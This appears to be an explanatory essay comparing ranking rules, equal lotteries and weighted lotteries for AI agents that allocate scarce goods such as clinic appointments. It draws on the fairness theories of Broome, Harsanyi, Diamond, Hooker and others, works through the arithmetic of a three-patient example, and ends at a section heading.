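# Should AI Agents Use Weighted Lotteries to Allocate Scarce Indivisible Goods?

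## The problem: more claimants than places

An indivisible good, such as a hospital appointment, a donor kidney or a school place, goes whole to one recipient or not at all. Often more people have good reason to want such a good than there are units of it, so whoever allocates it needs a rule for deciding who goes without. Hospitals, school authorities and visa offices have used many such rules, based on need, merit, time spent waiting, order of arrival or chance. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on behalf of a person or an organisation, now do part of this work, for instance in medical booking and in triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). An agent could give the good to the person with the strongest claim, do the same but draw lots when claims are equal, or run a weighted lottery, in which everyone with a claim has a chance and stronger claims get better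 chances.

Suppose a specialist's patient cancels, leaving the clinic's booking agent with one slot to fill. Ana, Ben and Cy are on the waiting list, and all want it. The clinic scores the strength of their claims at 5, 3 and 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the same numbers also measure how much each would benefit from the earlier visit. In real cases claim and benefit can differ, since someone who has waited a year may have a strong claim to the next slot but benefit no more from it than a newcomer would.

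Economists who study fair division call an allocation envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) treats envy-freeness as one of the standard criteria of fairness and points out that no single definition of fairness is achievable in every case. When three people want one slot, the agent cannot award it in an envy-free way, because both losers will prefer the winner's share. The agent can still divide the chance of getting the slot, and the dispute is about whether it should.

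### Claims, and the two kinds of agent

A claimant is a person with a claim to the good. A claim is a reason to give the good to that particular person, and the allocator owes it to that person to respect it. The term comes from the philosopher John Broome. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies it to decisions made with predictive software, and says a claim can rest on need, desert or merit. Waiting time is another common ground. Some claims exist only once there is something to hand out. For example, the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company until it has an opening.

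Jain and colleagues distinguish claims from benefits and rights. An allocator can add benefits together and, once the total is known, need not consider the person who lost any further. A right decides who gets the good regardless of anyone else's situation. The strength of a claim, however, is how much it weighs against other people's claims to the same good. Ana has no right to the slot, only a stronger claim than Ben's, and his claim remains even when the clinic prefers hers.

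An allocating agent, such as the clinic's booking agent, is an AI system that decides or recommends who gets the good. A claimant's agent tries to obtain the good for one person. If Ana asks the assistant on her phone to find an earlier appointment, that assistant is working for her, not for Ben or Cy.

Claimants' agents are already booking medical appointments. Since August, adults in the United States have been able to find a doctor and book a visit in Google's Gemini app through the online scheduling company Zocdoc, according to HLTH's *Zocdoc and Google Bring Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking to Gemini* (2026). In October, Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reported that the company had opened its platform directly to AI agents if they register and get the patient's consent before booking or cancelling. Zocdoc's traffic from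 agents had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Its chief executive, Kharraz (2026), says in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that this traffic doubled roughly every ten days from early September. He has a financial interest in the trend, because Zocdoc earns a fee when it brings a provider a new patient. Bruce (2026), in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, thinks hospitals will have to block patients' agents or build their own.

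AI agents that allocate scarce goods differ in how much they decide. Amazon sells hospitals a telephone agent that books appointments without staff, but Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that it gives no clinical advice and passes urgent calls to a person. Smart Triage, which is open to more than a million patients in England, decides more. Patients describe their symptoms, the software sorts the request at once, and those who need an appointment book it directly; at most practices a receptionist or a doctor used to do the sorting, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026). The health service's own triage tool either directs patients to a service, such as a GP or a pharmacy, or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial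 intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (2026). It should reach 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the NHS App by April 2028, though The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) cautions that no independent publication supported the trial's headline result, a 29% cut in phone queues. In North Carolina, the Duke Cancer Institute is putting an AI voice agent on the nurse triage line at all eight of its sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Scale AI is also marketing to hospitals, and its *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) lists "which patient gets seen next" among the small decisions that fill a hospital's day.

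### The rules an agent could follow

Many American hospitals fill cancelled appointments on a roughly first-come, first-served basis, using software much simpler than an AI agent. *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling* (Woodcock, Profeta and Siegel, 2026) surveyed 127 health systems, all of them academic medical centres, children's hospitals or cancer centres, and 90 reported using an automated waitlist. When a slot opens, the software sends an offer to a batch of patients at once, typically about ten, and the first to accept gets the appointment. In ten systems studied closely, chosen for their high fill rates, an accepted offer brought the visit forward by a median of 36 days.

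The rule rewards speed, which has little to do with need. One manager told Woodcock and colleagues that "whoever sees it first gets the spot" and that some patients never have a chance. Another said that offers went out only in English and Spanish, so a patient who needed Creole would not get one. Half of the ten systems reduce the advantage of speed by giving some groups priority, such as more urgent cases. Many offered slots also go unfilled by the waitlist, which filled a median of 25% across the 90 systems. The choice of rule matters only for slots that several people want.

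A ranking rule orders claimants by score and serves them from the top until the goods run out, so Ana gets the slot. An equal lottery ignores the scores and gives every eligible claimant the same chance. A weighted lottery gives claimants different chances according to stated weights, usually the strengths of their claims. The clinic could run one by drawing one of ten tickets, five with Ana's name, three with Ben's and two with Cy's.

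Other rules mix ranking with chance. A tie-break lottery is an equal draw held only among claimants who tie under the ranking rule. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 contain no tie, so Ana would get the slot. If Ben also scored 5, he and Ana would draw for it. A partial lottery gives some goods to the strongest claimants outright and draws lots for the rest among claimants near the cut-off. It requires at least two slots. With two, Ana would get one, and Ben and Cy would draw for the other. A reserve is a share of the goods set aside for a named group, with its own order or its own draw. A clinic might hold back one cancelled slot in five for patients who cannot receive text messages.

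### What each rule gives Ana, Ben and Cy

One way to compare the rules is by expected benefit, which is the sum of each possible outcome's benefit times its probability. For the weighted lottery, this is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8.

| Rule | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Cy's chance | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Weighted lottery | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.8 |
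| Equal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.33 |

The table has no row for first come, first served because the claimants' chances depend on who happens to be looking at a phone. The rule's expected benefit could be anywhere between 2 and 5.

The weighted lottery yields 1.2 units less benefit than the ranking rule, a loss of 24%, and the equal lottery yields a third less. These figures depend heavily on how far apart the claims are. If the three scores were 5, 4.9 and 4.8, a weighted lottery would yield only about 0.1 units less than the ranking rule.

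Jain and colleagues state the rules for any number of people and goods. Each person has a score, and the allocator picks one winner per round until the goods are gone. Under the ranking rule, the remaining person with the highest score wins each round. In an equal lottery, everyone still in the draw has the same chance in each round. In their version of the weighted lottery, a person's chance in each round is their score divided by the sum of the scores of everyone still in the draw.

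With more than one slot, people's chances are no longer strictly proportional to their claims. Suppose the clinic had two slots and drew twice, removing the first winner's tickets before the second draw. Ana would then have about an 84% chance of getting a slot, Ben 68% and Cy 49%. Ana's chance is two and a half times Cy's when there is one slot, but only about 1.7 times Cy's when there are two.

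### Where the three positions part

On one view, the agent should use the ranking rule and send Ana to the specialist, because she would benefit most. Broome holds, and Jain and colleagues agree, that fairness calls for chances in proportion to claims, so Ana should have the best chance, but Ben and Cy should have one too. On a third view, the agent should rank the claimants first and draw lots only among those who rank equally.

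An important question is whether a chance has any value to a claimant who loses. Broome thinks it does, because having had the chance gives the claimant partial fairness, which he calls surrogate satisfaction. To someone who counts only benefits, Ben is no better off with three losing tickets than with none, since he does not see the specialist either way. People who would hold a lottery only among equal claimants have to explain why Ben should have an even chance against Ana when his score is 5 and no chance when it is 4.9.

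The three rules also differ in what an allocator must measure. A ranking rule needs only the order of the claims. A tie-break lottery also needs a way to tell when two claims are equally strong. A weighted lottery requires a measure of how much stronger one claim is than another, because 50% and 20% are the right chances only if Ana's claim is two and a half times as strong as Cy's. Jain and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the scores is a reason to use a weighted lottery, even though it needs the most detailed measurements. Under a ranking rule, a small scoring error can guarantee that someone is refused, and if many allocators rely on the same model, they repeat the error for the same people. The result is systemic exclusion, in which every allocator these people apply to turns them down.

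A lottery also gives up some expected benefit. Ashia Wilson, one of the three researchers, said in MIT News' *When allocating scarce resources with AI, randomization can improve fairness* (2024) that this loss is often relatively small. That is plausible when claims are similar in strength, but harder to accept for Ana, Ben and Cy. In their case, the weighted lottery gives the slot to someone other than Ana half the time and loses about a quarter of the expected benefit.

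A lottery also depends on an honest draw. Anyone who has the scores can check a ranking by sorting them again, but a single lottery result is weak evidence that the draw was fair. Cy would win a fair draw one time in five, but could also win a rigged one. A clinic that leaves the draw to an AI agent therefore needs a way to show Ana that the agent used the published weights, drew once and kept the result.

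## The case for giving the good to whoever benefits most

A clinic that runs the weighted lottery knows Ana's score before it draws. If Cy wins, Cy gets 2 units of benefit, while Ana, who would have got 5, goes on waiting. On the maximizing view, which holds that a scarce good should go wherever it does the most good, the clinic has taken a pointless risk, because the draw doesn't produce a second appointment and might give the only one to someone it helps less.

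*Fair Bias* (Segal, 2004) describes a case with higher stakes. Two patients are dying, and the hospital has one dose of a medicine that would save the first with a probability of one half or the second with a probability of one quarter. A draw weighted by those figures gives the first patient the dose two times in three. The first patient's chance of survival is then one third and the second's is one twelfth, so the chance that anyone survives drops from 50% to about 42%. A hospital that met 120 such pairs could expect to save 60 people by always treating the patient with the better odds, but only 50 by using the draw. On average, the draw would save 20 fewer of the patients with better odds and 10 more of the others.

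### What the draw costs

The weighted lottery loses 1.2 units, or 24%, on average, but the loss depends on who wins. Ana wins half the time, and the clinic loses nothing. Ben wins three times in ten, which loses 2 units, and Cy wins two times in ten, which loses 3.

The lottery's average loss grows as Ana's score rises further above the others. If her score were 10, with Ben and Cy still at 3 and 2, the loss would be about 2.5 units, and at 20 it would be about 3.5. The growth slows because her share of the tickets also rises, from 50% to 67% and then 80%. The average loss never reaches 5, the sum of Ben's and Cy's scores. As a percentage of the best possible result, the loss peaks at about 26% and then falls.

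Segal calculates that if two claimants would gain *u* and *v*, a lottery weighted by benefit gives them expected benefits of *u*²/(*u* + *v*) and *v*²/(*u* + *v*). If *u* is the larger benefit, the total expected benefit is *v*(*u* − *v*)/(*u* + *v*) less than if the good simply went to the claimant who would gain *u*.

| Ratio of the two benefits | Weaker claimant's chance in a weighted lottery | Benefit lost, weighted lottery | Benefit lost, equal lottery |
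|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 47.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 to 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 2.4 to 1 | 29.4% | 17.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 40% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 8.2% | 45% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

A weighted lottery between two people therefore never loses much more than a sixth of the available benefit, whereas an equal lottery can lose nearly half. The losses are larger on longer lists. If Ana, at 5, were up against ten patients who each scored 1, she would hold only a third of the tickets, and the weighted lottery would lose 53% of the benefit. Automated waitlists commonly have that many people.

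### Harsanyi's argument

The economist John Harsanyi gave the maximizing view a formal foundation in 1955. His theorem, as set out in Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Each outcome then has a utility, a number that represents how good it is for that person, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. He assumed that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. Finally, he assumed that society is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is, and prefers one if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other.

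These assumptions imply that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone's utility has the same weight, the best policy has the largest total expected benefit, which for a single slot means the ranking rule. Harsanyi's proof was incomplete, but others have since supplied rigorous ones. Economists still dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximize total welfare, or only a formula that looks like it.

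The axiom that rules out a preference for fair lotteries is called independence. If society is indifferent between two options, it must remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Suppose a kidney would do patients A and B equal good, so that giving it to A is as good as giving it to B. If a coin toss is then added to each option, the original award goes ahead on heads and B gets the kidney on tails. The award to A becomes a fair toss between A and B, while the award to B is unchanged because B gets the kidney either way. By independence the two options are still equally good, so the toss is no better than giving B the kidney.

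*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) reaches the same result from State Dominance, the condition that two plans are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however events turn out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether A or B gets a kidney, and either outcome would be equally good. If the coin lands heads, A gets the kidney, just as A would if it were awarded to A outright. If it lands tails, B gets the kidney, which is just as good. The toss is therefore no better than giving the kidney to A outright.

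When the benefits differ, lotteries do worse still. A lottery's value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so giving Ben or Cy any chance of winning is worse than giving the slot to Ana, who benefits most. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, argued that the axioms behind this reasoning are "absolutely inescapable" for anyone who makes policy.

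### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond replied that the toss is plainly better. Either way, only one patient gets the kidney, but the toss gives both a "fair shake", as Diamond put it. This view is an old one. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial, whom Epstein and Segal quote, held that the crew should have drawn lots, because a draw puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality.

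Diamond's example is a tie, so a supporter of the ranking rule might accept that a lottery is better there and use one to break ties. But this concession is hard to limit to ties. If the toss is better by some definite amount when A and B would benefit equally, it should still be better when A would benefit slightly more, since so small a difference could hardly cancel the gain in fairness. Piller attributes this argument to Broome in *Treating Broome Fairly* (2016). A maximizer therefore has good reason to deny that the lottery is better even in a tie.

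One objection to Diamond's reasoning is that it would never let anyone hand over the kidney. If the coin lands heads, giving the kidney to A is again an outright award, so another toss would again seem fairer, and the hospital would keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal answer that after the first toss, B has had an equal chance and lost, so the two no longer have equal rights to the kidney, and a decision-maker who respects the procedure carries out its result. An allocating agent would need to take earlier draws into account, because if it looked only at the current waiting list, it would have the same reason to draw every time.

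Harsanyi also asked, in 1975, why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Accidents of birth and life history have already distributed luck at random, so an artificial draw seems superfluous. Epstein and Segal agree that if natural chance has already served as the coin toss, a second toss may do harm. They recommend a toss only where society is still indifferent between the two awards. Harsanyi's point seems weak for a clinic, because the luck that made Ben ill gave him a reason to want the slot but no chance of getting it.

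Broome suggested a way to keep both the axioms and the toss. If fair treatment matters, then A getting the kidney after a fair toss is a different and better outcome than A getting it without one. The toss then gives a better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, so preferring it satisfies State Dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but note that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Broome's suggestion also makes Harsanyi's argument much weaker. Once a fair procedure can count as part of an outcome, the axioms no longer settle whether a clinic should draw lots, and the clinic has to decide how much the procedure is worth.

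### Putting a value on chances

Bradley and Stefánsson count chances themselves as part of an outcome's value. In standard theory, a 50% chance of a kidney is worth half as much as the kidney. Suppose instead that, on a scale where the kidney is worth 1, a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6 to each of two patients, A and B. Tossing a coin then produces a total value of 1.2, while giving the kidney to either patient outright produces 1, so someone who simply maximizes the total will toss the coin.

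In rank-dependent theories, however, which are the alternatives to expected utility theory that philosophers most often defend, a cautious person values a half chance at less than half the good, so a toss would lower the total. Bradley and Stefánsson find that these theories can favour the toss only on rather contrived assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients'. They prefer a theory they call chance-sensitive utility, in which people can care about chances for their own sake, and a planner who dislikes inequality can dislike unequal chances too. This theory makes a preference for the toss coherent but does not show how much a chance is worth. To justify the weighted lottery for Ana, Ben and Cy, their three chances would have to be worth at least 1.2 units more than the expected benefit they carry.

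For society's preferences, Epstein and Segal replace independence with a weaker axiom and add a strict preference for tossing the coin in cases like Diamond's. They prove that society's ranking must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple version adds up the products of every two different people's expected benefits, counting each pair twice, and then adds λ times the sum of the squares, where λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the formula ranks options as a plain total would, and lower values penalize unequal expected benefits more heavily.

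The ranking rule gives Ana an expected benefit of 5 and the others nothing, for a score of 25λ. The weighted lottery gives the three expected benefits of 2.5, 0.9 and 0.4, for a score of 7.22λ + 7.22. The lottery scores higher only if λ is below about 0.41. With a λ of 0.8, a clinic would toss a coin between equal claims but still give Ana the slot. Someone can therefore accept everything Diamond said about ties without accepting a weighted lottery among claims as far apart as 5, 3 and 2.

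Segal also finds that chances exactly proportional to benefit are the best choice if a clinic is maximizing the sum of the square roots of people's expected benefits, and that no other formula of this kind gives the same result for every pair of claimants. A clinic that runs the weighted lottery acts as if a little expected benefit matters much more when it goes to someone who has none than when it goes to Ana.

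### A life against a finger

In *Fairness*, Brad Hooker (2005) argues against the weighted lottery with a simpler case. Two people need a dose of medicine that won't work if divided, one to stay alive and the other to save a little finger. Hooker supposes that a life is roughly a thousand times more important than a finger, so a lottery weighted by their claims would give them chances of 999 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. He asks how it could be right to take any risk that the wrong person gets the medicine.

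The draw lowers the expected benefit by only 0.1%, far less than a weighted lottery between claims of 2 to 1 would. The example still counts against weighted lotteries, because the draw seems to achieve nothing that would justify even that small loss. Hardly anyone would think the person with the injured finger had a complaint if the doctor simply saved the other's life. The problem gets worse with more claimants. If 999 people each wanted the medicine for a finger, they would hold half the tickets between them, and the dying person would have only an even chance of getting it.

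Hooker argues that weighted lotteries are unfair, though he is not a maximizer. He accepts that fairness can conflict with doing the most good, and he favours an equal lottery when claims are equal. But if one person deserves a good four times as much as another, he sees no unfairness in giving it to the more deserving person and no merit in an 80–20 draw. If he is right, a clinic that sends Ana to the specialist has no loss of fairness to weigh against the benefit. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Dividing the indivisible*, name several other philosophers who share his verdict on the medicine, including Piller.

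Piller nevertheless thinks the example is badly chosen, since a life is worth so much more than a finger that the reaction may come from concern for the benefit. He instead imagines two people who finish a shared task early, so one of them can go home. Both would benefit equally from the time off, but one did far more of the work. Piller would still feel uneasy if a weighted draw let the other go home. But if one did only slightly more, he thinks a weighted draw is a good idea, and he objects that Hooker would have to call it unfair.

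### Broome's reply

Broome treats fairness as one consideration to be weighed against the good each option would do, so he does not have to recommend a draw for the medicine. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing because the greater good overrides fairness. By the same reasoning, the dying patient should get the medicine.

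Sometimes the balance favours a lottery. Wintein and Heilmann illustrate this with Ann and Bonny, who both need the same kidney to survive. Ann would gain 25 years of life from it and Bonny 20, so a maximizer would give it to Ann. On Broome's view, as they present it, the two women have equal claims, because the hospital owes it to each of them to save her life. An equal lottery is then the right choice overall, even though it lowers the expected gain from 25 years to 22.5.

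Piller adds that a weighted lottery can be less fair overall than giving the good to the person with the stronger claim. The procedure is fair because chances match claims, but the result may be unfair because the weaker claim can win. When the claims stand at 51 to 49, that result would be only slightly unfair, and taking away a 49% chance would be worse. At 90 to 10, Piller thinks the clinic sacrifices little fairness by removing the 10% chance and avoids the risk of a seriously unfair result. He points out that Broome himself recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

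This settles the medicine case, but the case of Ana, Ben and Cy falls somewhere in the middle, and Broome has no formula for weighing fairness against benefit. An allocating agent would need one, or at least an instruction about how much benefit to give up for fair chances. A maximizer would give up none. Harsanyi's axioms support that position, but only for people who already agree that tossing a coin between equals is no better than simply giving the good to one of them.

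### Lotteries a maximizer can accept

A maximizer has no objection to a lottery that doesn't reduce the benefit or that improves the results. The clearest case is an exact tie, where drawing lots loses nothing. On Harsanyi's argument it gains nothing either, so the clinic could just as well choose by surname. When scores are too rough to distinguish between patients, the result is close to a tie, which is one argument for partial lotteries.

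Drawing lots can also show which treatment works. If nobody knows whether an earlier visit helps patients like Ana, the clinic can assign some visits at random and compare how the winners and losers fare. A weighted lottery works for this if every patient in the study has some chance of winning and some chance of losing, and the clinic records those chances so that analysts can correct for them. Later patients benefit from what the clinic learns. The maximizer would stop using the lottery once the answer is clear.

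Peterson, in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, goes further and defends a lottery for pandemic flu vaccine on purely consequentialist grounds, which judge actions only by their outcomes. He objects to the principles several governments had adopted, which gave weight to factors such as a person's ability to contribute to society.

Lotteries can also reduce the incentive to cheat. An official who takes bribes or plays favourites has less to offer when a draw decides, which was part of the judge's reasoning in the longboat case. Claimants have less to gain by exaggerating, too. If Ben overstated his symptoms until he scored 6, his chance would rise from 0% to 100% under the ranking rule, from 30% to 46% in the weighted lottery, and not at all in an equal lottery.

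## The case for chances in proportion to claims

A maximizer accepts a lottery only for its effects, such as better evidence or less cheating, but Broome's defence of lotteries doesn't depend on effects. On the theory he set out in a short 1990 paper, *Fairness*, the clinic owes something to each of Ana, Ben and Cy, and it treats Ben and Cy unfairly if it passes over them simply because Ana's claim is stronger. Piller reconstructs the theory from Broome's text and argues that most commentators have misread it.

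### Broome's theory

A claim is something the allocator owes the claimant, so benefits to other people don't strengthen it. If Ben were a surgeon whose quick recovery would help dozens of other patients, the clinic would have a reason to see him first, but his claim would be no stronger. Need alone doesn't create a claim either. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

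Broome holds that fairness concerns how an allocator treats claimants relative to one another. When claims are equal, fairness requires only equal treatment, so if two patients have equal claims to one slot, a clinic would be perfectly fair if it left the slot empty. Broome doesn't recommend this, because he thinks morality in general also requires satisfying claims, and an empty slot fails that separate requirement completely. The waste usually matters more than the unfairness of giving one patient the slot. Piller thinks there are exceptions, such as when two children would rather give up a family outing than draw lots over where to go and risk seeing the other win.

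For claims that differ, Broome's rule is that they "should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". With a divisible good the rule is easy to follow. Newey (2022), in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, gives the example of Anna, whose claim to something like a sum of money is twice as strong as Arron's and who should therefore get twice as much. The clinic can't do this with a single appointment. Whoever gets it has everything and the others have nothing, which is out of proportion to any set of claims except one claim against none. But the clinic can still put people's chances in proportion. If *c*ᵢ is the strength of one claimant's claim and there are *n* claimants, that claimant's chance is

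*p*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

The formula gives Ana, Ben and Cy chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If all the claims are equal, everyone's chance is 1/*n*, so an equal lottery is a special case of the formula. If a fourth patient with a score of 5 joined the list, the first three patients' chances would each fall by a third, to 33%, 20% and 13%, but Ana's would still be two and a half times Cy's.

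In Broome's theory, a weighted lottery is only second best because it makes people's chances proportional to their claims, but not what they receive. This is what he means by surrogate satisfaction. Piller thinks the phrase has led readers to confuse Broome's view with Kornhauser and Sager's 1988 view that a lottery divides an indivisible good by giving everyone an equal share of the chance. Piller objects to that view because nothing is left to allocate once a cake is divided, whereas one person still gets the whole good after the chances are handed out. Broome needs only the weaker premise that an allocator can treat people fairly or unfairly in giving out chances. Critics doubt that this does anything for the loser, but Broome doesn't claim that a losing ticket gives its holder part of the good.

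The theory also leaves open what people have claims to. Piller points out that if patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to a life-saving treatment than an old one, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical attention. A clinic that scores its patients 5, 3 and 2 has already taken a position on questions like this, and the formula doesn't test whether that position is right.

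### A claim that is only slightly weaker

In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argues for unequal chances using a case in which two people need some food equally, and it is fair for each to have a 50% chance of getting it. If one of them then becomes very slightly less needy, Broome finds it implausible that a fair chance for that person should now be zero.

Under a ranking rule with a tie-break lottery, Ben has a 50% chance if he and Ana both score 5. If he then improves slightly, to 4.9, his chance drops to zero and stays there even if he improves all the way to 1. The formula gives him 49.5% at 4.9 and a smaller chance with each further improvement.

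This is a good argument against the sudden drop, but many rules avoid the drop without making chances proportional to claims. A clinic could make chances proportional to the squares of the scores. Or it could give the weaker claimant a 50% chance when the claims are equal and reduce that chance evenly as the gap grows, reaching zero when the weaker claim is half as strong as the other.

| Ben's chance against Ana, who scores 5 | Ben at 5 | Ben at 4.9 | Ben at 3 | Ben at 2 |
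|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to scores | 50% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| Proportional to squared scores | 50% | 49.0% | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| Tapering to zero at half | 50% | 48% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking with a tie-break lottery | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The continuity argument rules out only the last row. Repeating the argument doesn't rule out any others, because a long series of small steps can reduce Ben's chance to zero as smoothly as to 28.6%. The argument supports only giving some chance to claimants whose claims are nearly equal.

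Broome doesn't insist on exact proportion. In a passage that Piller quotes, he says that equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and weaker claims require some. The tapering rule breaks the last condition, since it gives nothing to a claim less than half as strong as the strongest. Chances in proportion to squared scores meet all three conditions. Ana, Ben and Cy would have chances of about 66%, 24% and 10%, and the expected benefit would be 4.2 instead of 3.8. The clinic would give up a third less benefit than it does with the proportional lottery.

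The better argument for exact proportion comes from divisible goods. If two people make something together and one contributes more, Piller thinks it would be unfair for that person to take all of it, and the natural alternative is to share it in proportion to their contributions. The argument is that chances should be shared in the same way. The analogy is imperfect, because people keep their shares of a divisible good, while most people who are given a chance get nothing. Piller accepts that no argument from equal claims to unequal ones can be conclusive.

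Piller's reading of Broome further weakens the case for a weighted lottery among Ana, Ben and Cy. Piller favours a draw only when claims are close, and he stresses that Broome's theory doesn't itself determine how to weigh a fair procedure against the unfair result of a weaker claim winning. Broome endorses weighted lotteries only in examples where the claims are very close, and he says that even an equal lottery among roughly equal claims depends on "a complicated judgement". A clinic that holds a weighted lottery among claims as far apart as 5 and 2 therefore goes further than Broome did.

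Piller's view still has a sudden drop. If the clinic stops holding draws when one claim is three times as strong as another, the weaker claimant's chance falls from 25% to zero at that point. The choice may matter a great deal to the weaker claimant, but at the point where the clinic ought to switch, the two kinds of unfairness balance, so a draw and an outright award are about equally fair. People who would draw lots only in an exact tie can't defend their drop this way, because they think a draw is clearly fairer at 5 against 5 but adds no fairness at 5 against 4.9.

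### When one option serves more people

Weights can also depend on the number of people each option would serve. Suppose the clinic has a free two-hour slot. It could go to Iris, who needs all of it, or to four patients who need half an hour each. All five have equal claims.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses a case of this kind in which David needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug and five strangers need a fifth each. Most people think the five should obviously get it, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, and each stranger also stands to lose only one life, so nobody suffers five deaths. According to *A New Taurek Problem*, Taurek would toss a coin even between one person and hundreds, because he thinks there is no impersonal standpoint from which separate losses add up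 and because a coin shows equal respect to each person.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to a clinic. Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to David, or to a friend who would rather save him, and says that none of the strangers has a claim on it. The clinic's slot belongs to no patient, and all five patients have a claim. But David's question still applies, because each of the four would gain one visit and Iris would lose one. Broome also thinks that only the coin is fair, and he rejects three other procedures that Frances Kamm considers fair. The weights in his own theory come only from the strength of claims.

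The proportional draw gives Iris a one-in-five chance of being seen and the other four patients a four-in-five chance. *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) describes a simple way to run it, which Jens Timmermann proposed in 2004. The clinic puts each patient's name in a hat once, draws one and commits to seeing that person. It then sees anyone else it can fit in. If it draws Iris, nobody else fits, but if it draws any of the others, all four get their half-hour.

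| Rule | Iris's chance | Chance of each of the other four | Average number of patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Serve the greater number | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Proportional draw | 20% | 80% | 3.4 |

Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends this kind of draw against T. M. Scanlon, who favours serving the greater number. Scanlon objects that tossing a coin ignores people. If the clinic is about to toss between Iris and one other patient, and a second half-hour patient turns up, it will toss the same coin as if the newcomer weren't there. Saunders replies that serving the greater number has the same fault. If three patients are competing with one for a slot and a newcomer joins the one, the three still get the slot, so the newcomer makes no difference. In a proportional draw, the newcomer changes the odds from 75–25 to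 60–40. Scanlon could say that the newcomer would have mattered if the numbers had been different, but someone who prefers the coin could say that too.

Scanlon objects to the weighted lottery because he sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders thinks the metaphor works only if chance has already decided who is in the larger group. He imagines five people on a ship that breaks up in a storm. Four happen to reach a lifeboat and one is left in the water. Before the storm, each had an 80% chance of ending up in the larger group, so a policy of rescuing the larger group gives everyone an 80% chance of survival. A proportional draw would give everyone 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. All five would therefore have agreed in advance to rescuing the larger group. But a fisherman who always sails alone, in waters where other people always sail in groups of four, has no chance of being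 in the larger group, so he has good reason to object to that policy.

Both situations arise in clinics. If Iris needs two hours this time because of an unusual test result, she will probably be among the half-hour patients next time, and always serving the greater number will be better for everyone in the long run. Other patients need long visits every time, for example because they have a disability or need an interpreter. The case for a draw is strongest for these patients, because if every clinic served the greater number, they would lose out every time, a form of systemic exclusion. Saunders admits that it can be hard to tell whether luck has already given people a fair chance of being in the larger group, and that even the fisherman may gain from a general policy of saving the greater number, since he could be in the larger group when a building burns down. Clinics can tell more easily,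 because their records show who regularly needs long slots.

Iwao Hirose has objected to letting people pool their chances in the draw. If each of the five patients starts with a one-fifth chance, it isn't clear why four of them may combine theirs to get four fifths each. Without pooling, the highest chance that everyone can have equally is one half, which means going back to a coin toss. With pooling, the clinic could just as well draw the name of someone to turn away. Drawing any one of the four would then shut out all of them, so Iris would win four times in five.

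Saunders answers that the clinic can draw lots to decide whom to turn away without pooling anything. His example has three people, but the method works here too. The clinic strikes out names at random, one at a time, until it can see everyone who remains. Iris gets the slot only if hers is the last name left, which happens one time in five. Otherwise the clinic strikes her name earlier and can then see all four of the others, including any whose names it has already struck out, because bringing them back takes nothing from Iris. The chances are again one fifth for Iris and four fifths for the others.

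### Overlapping groups

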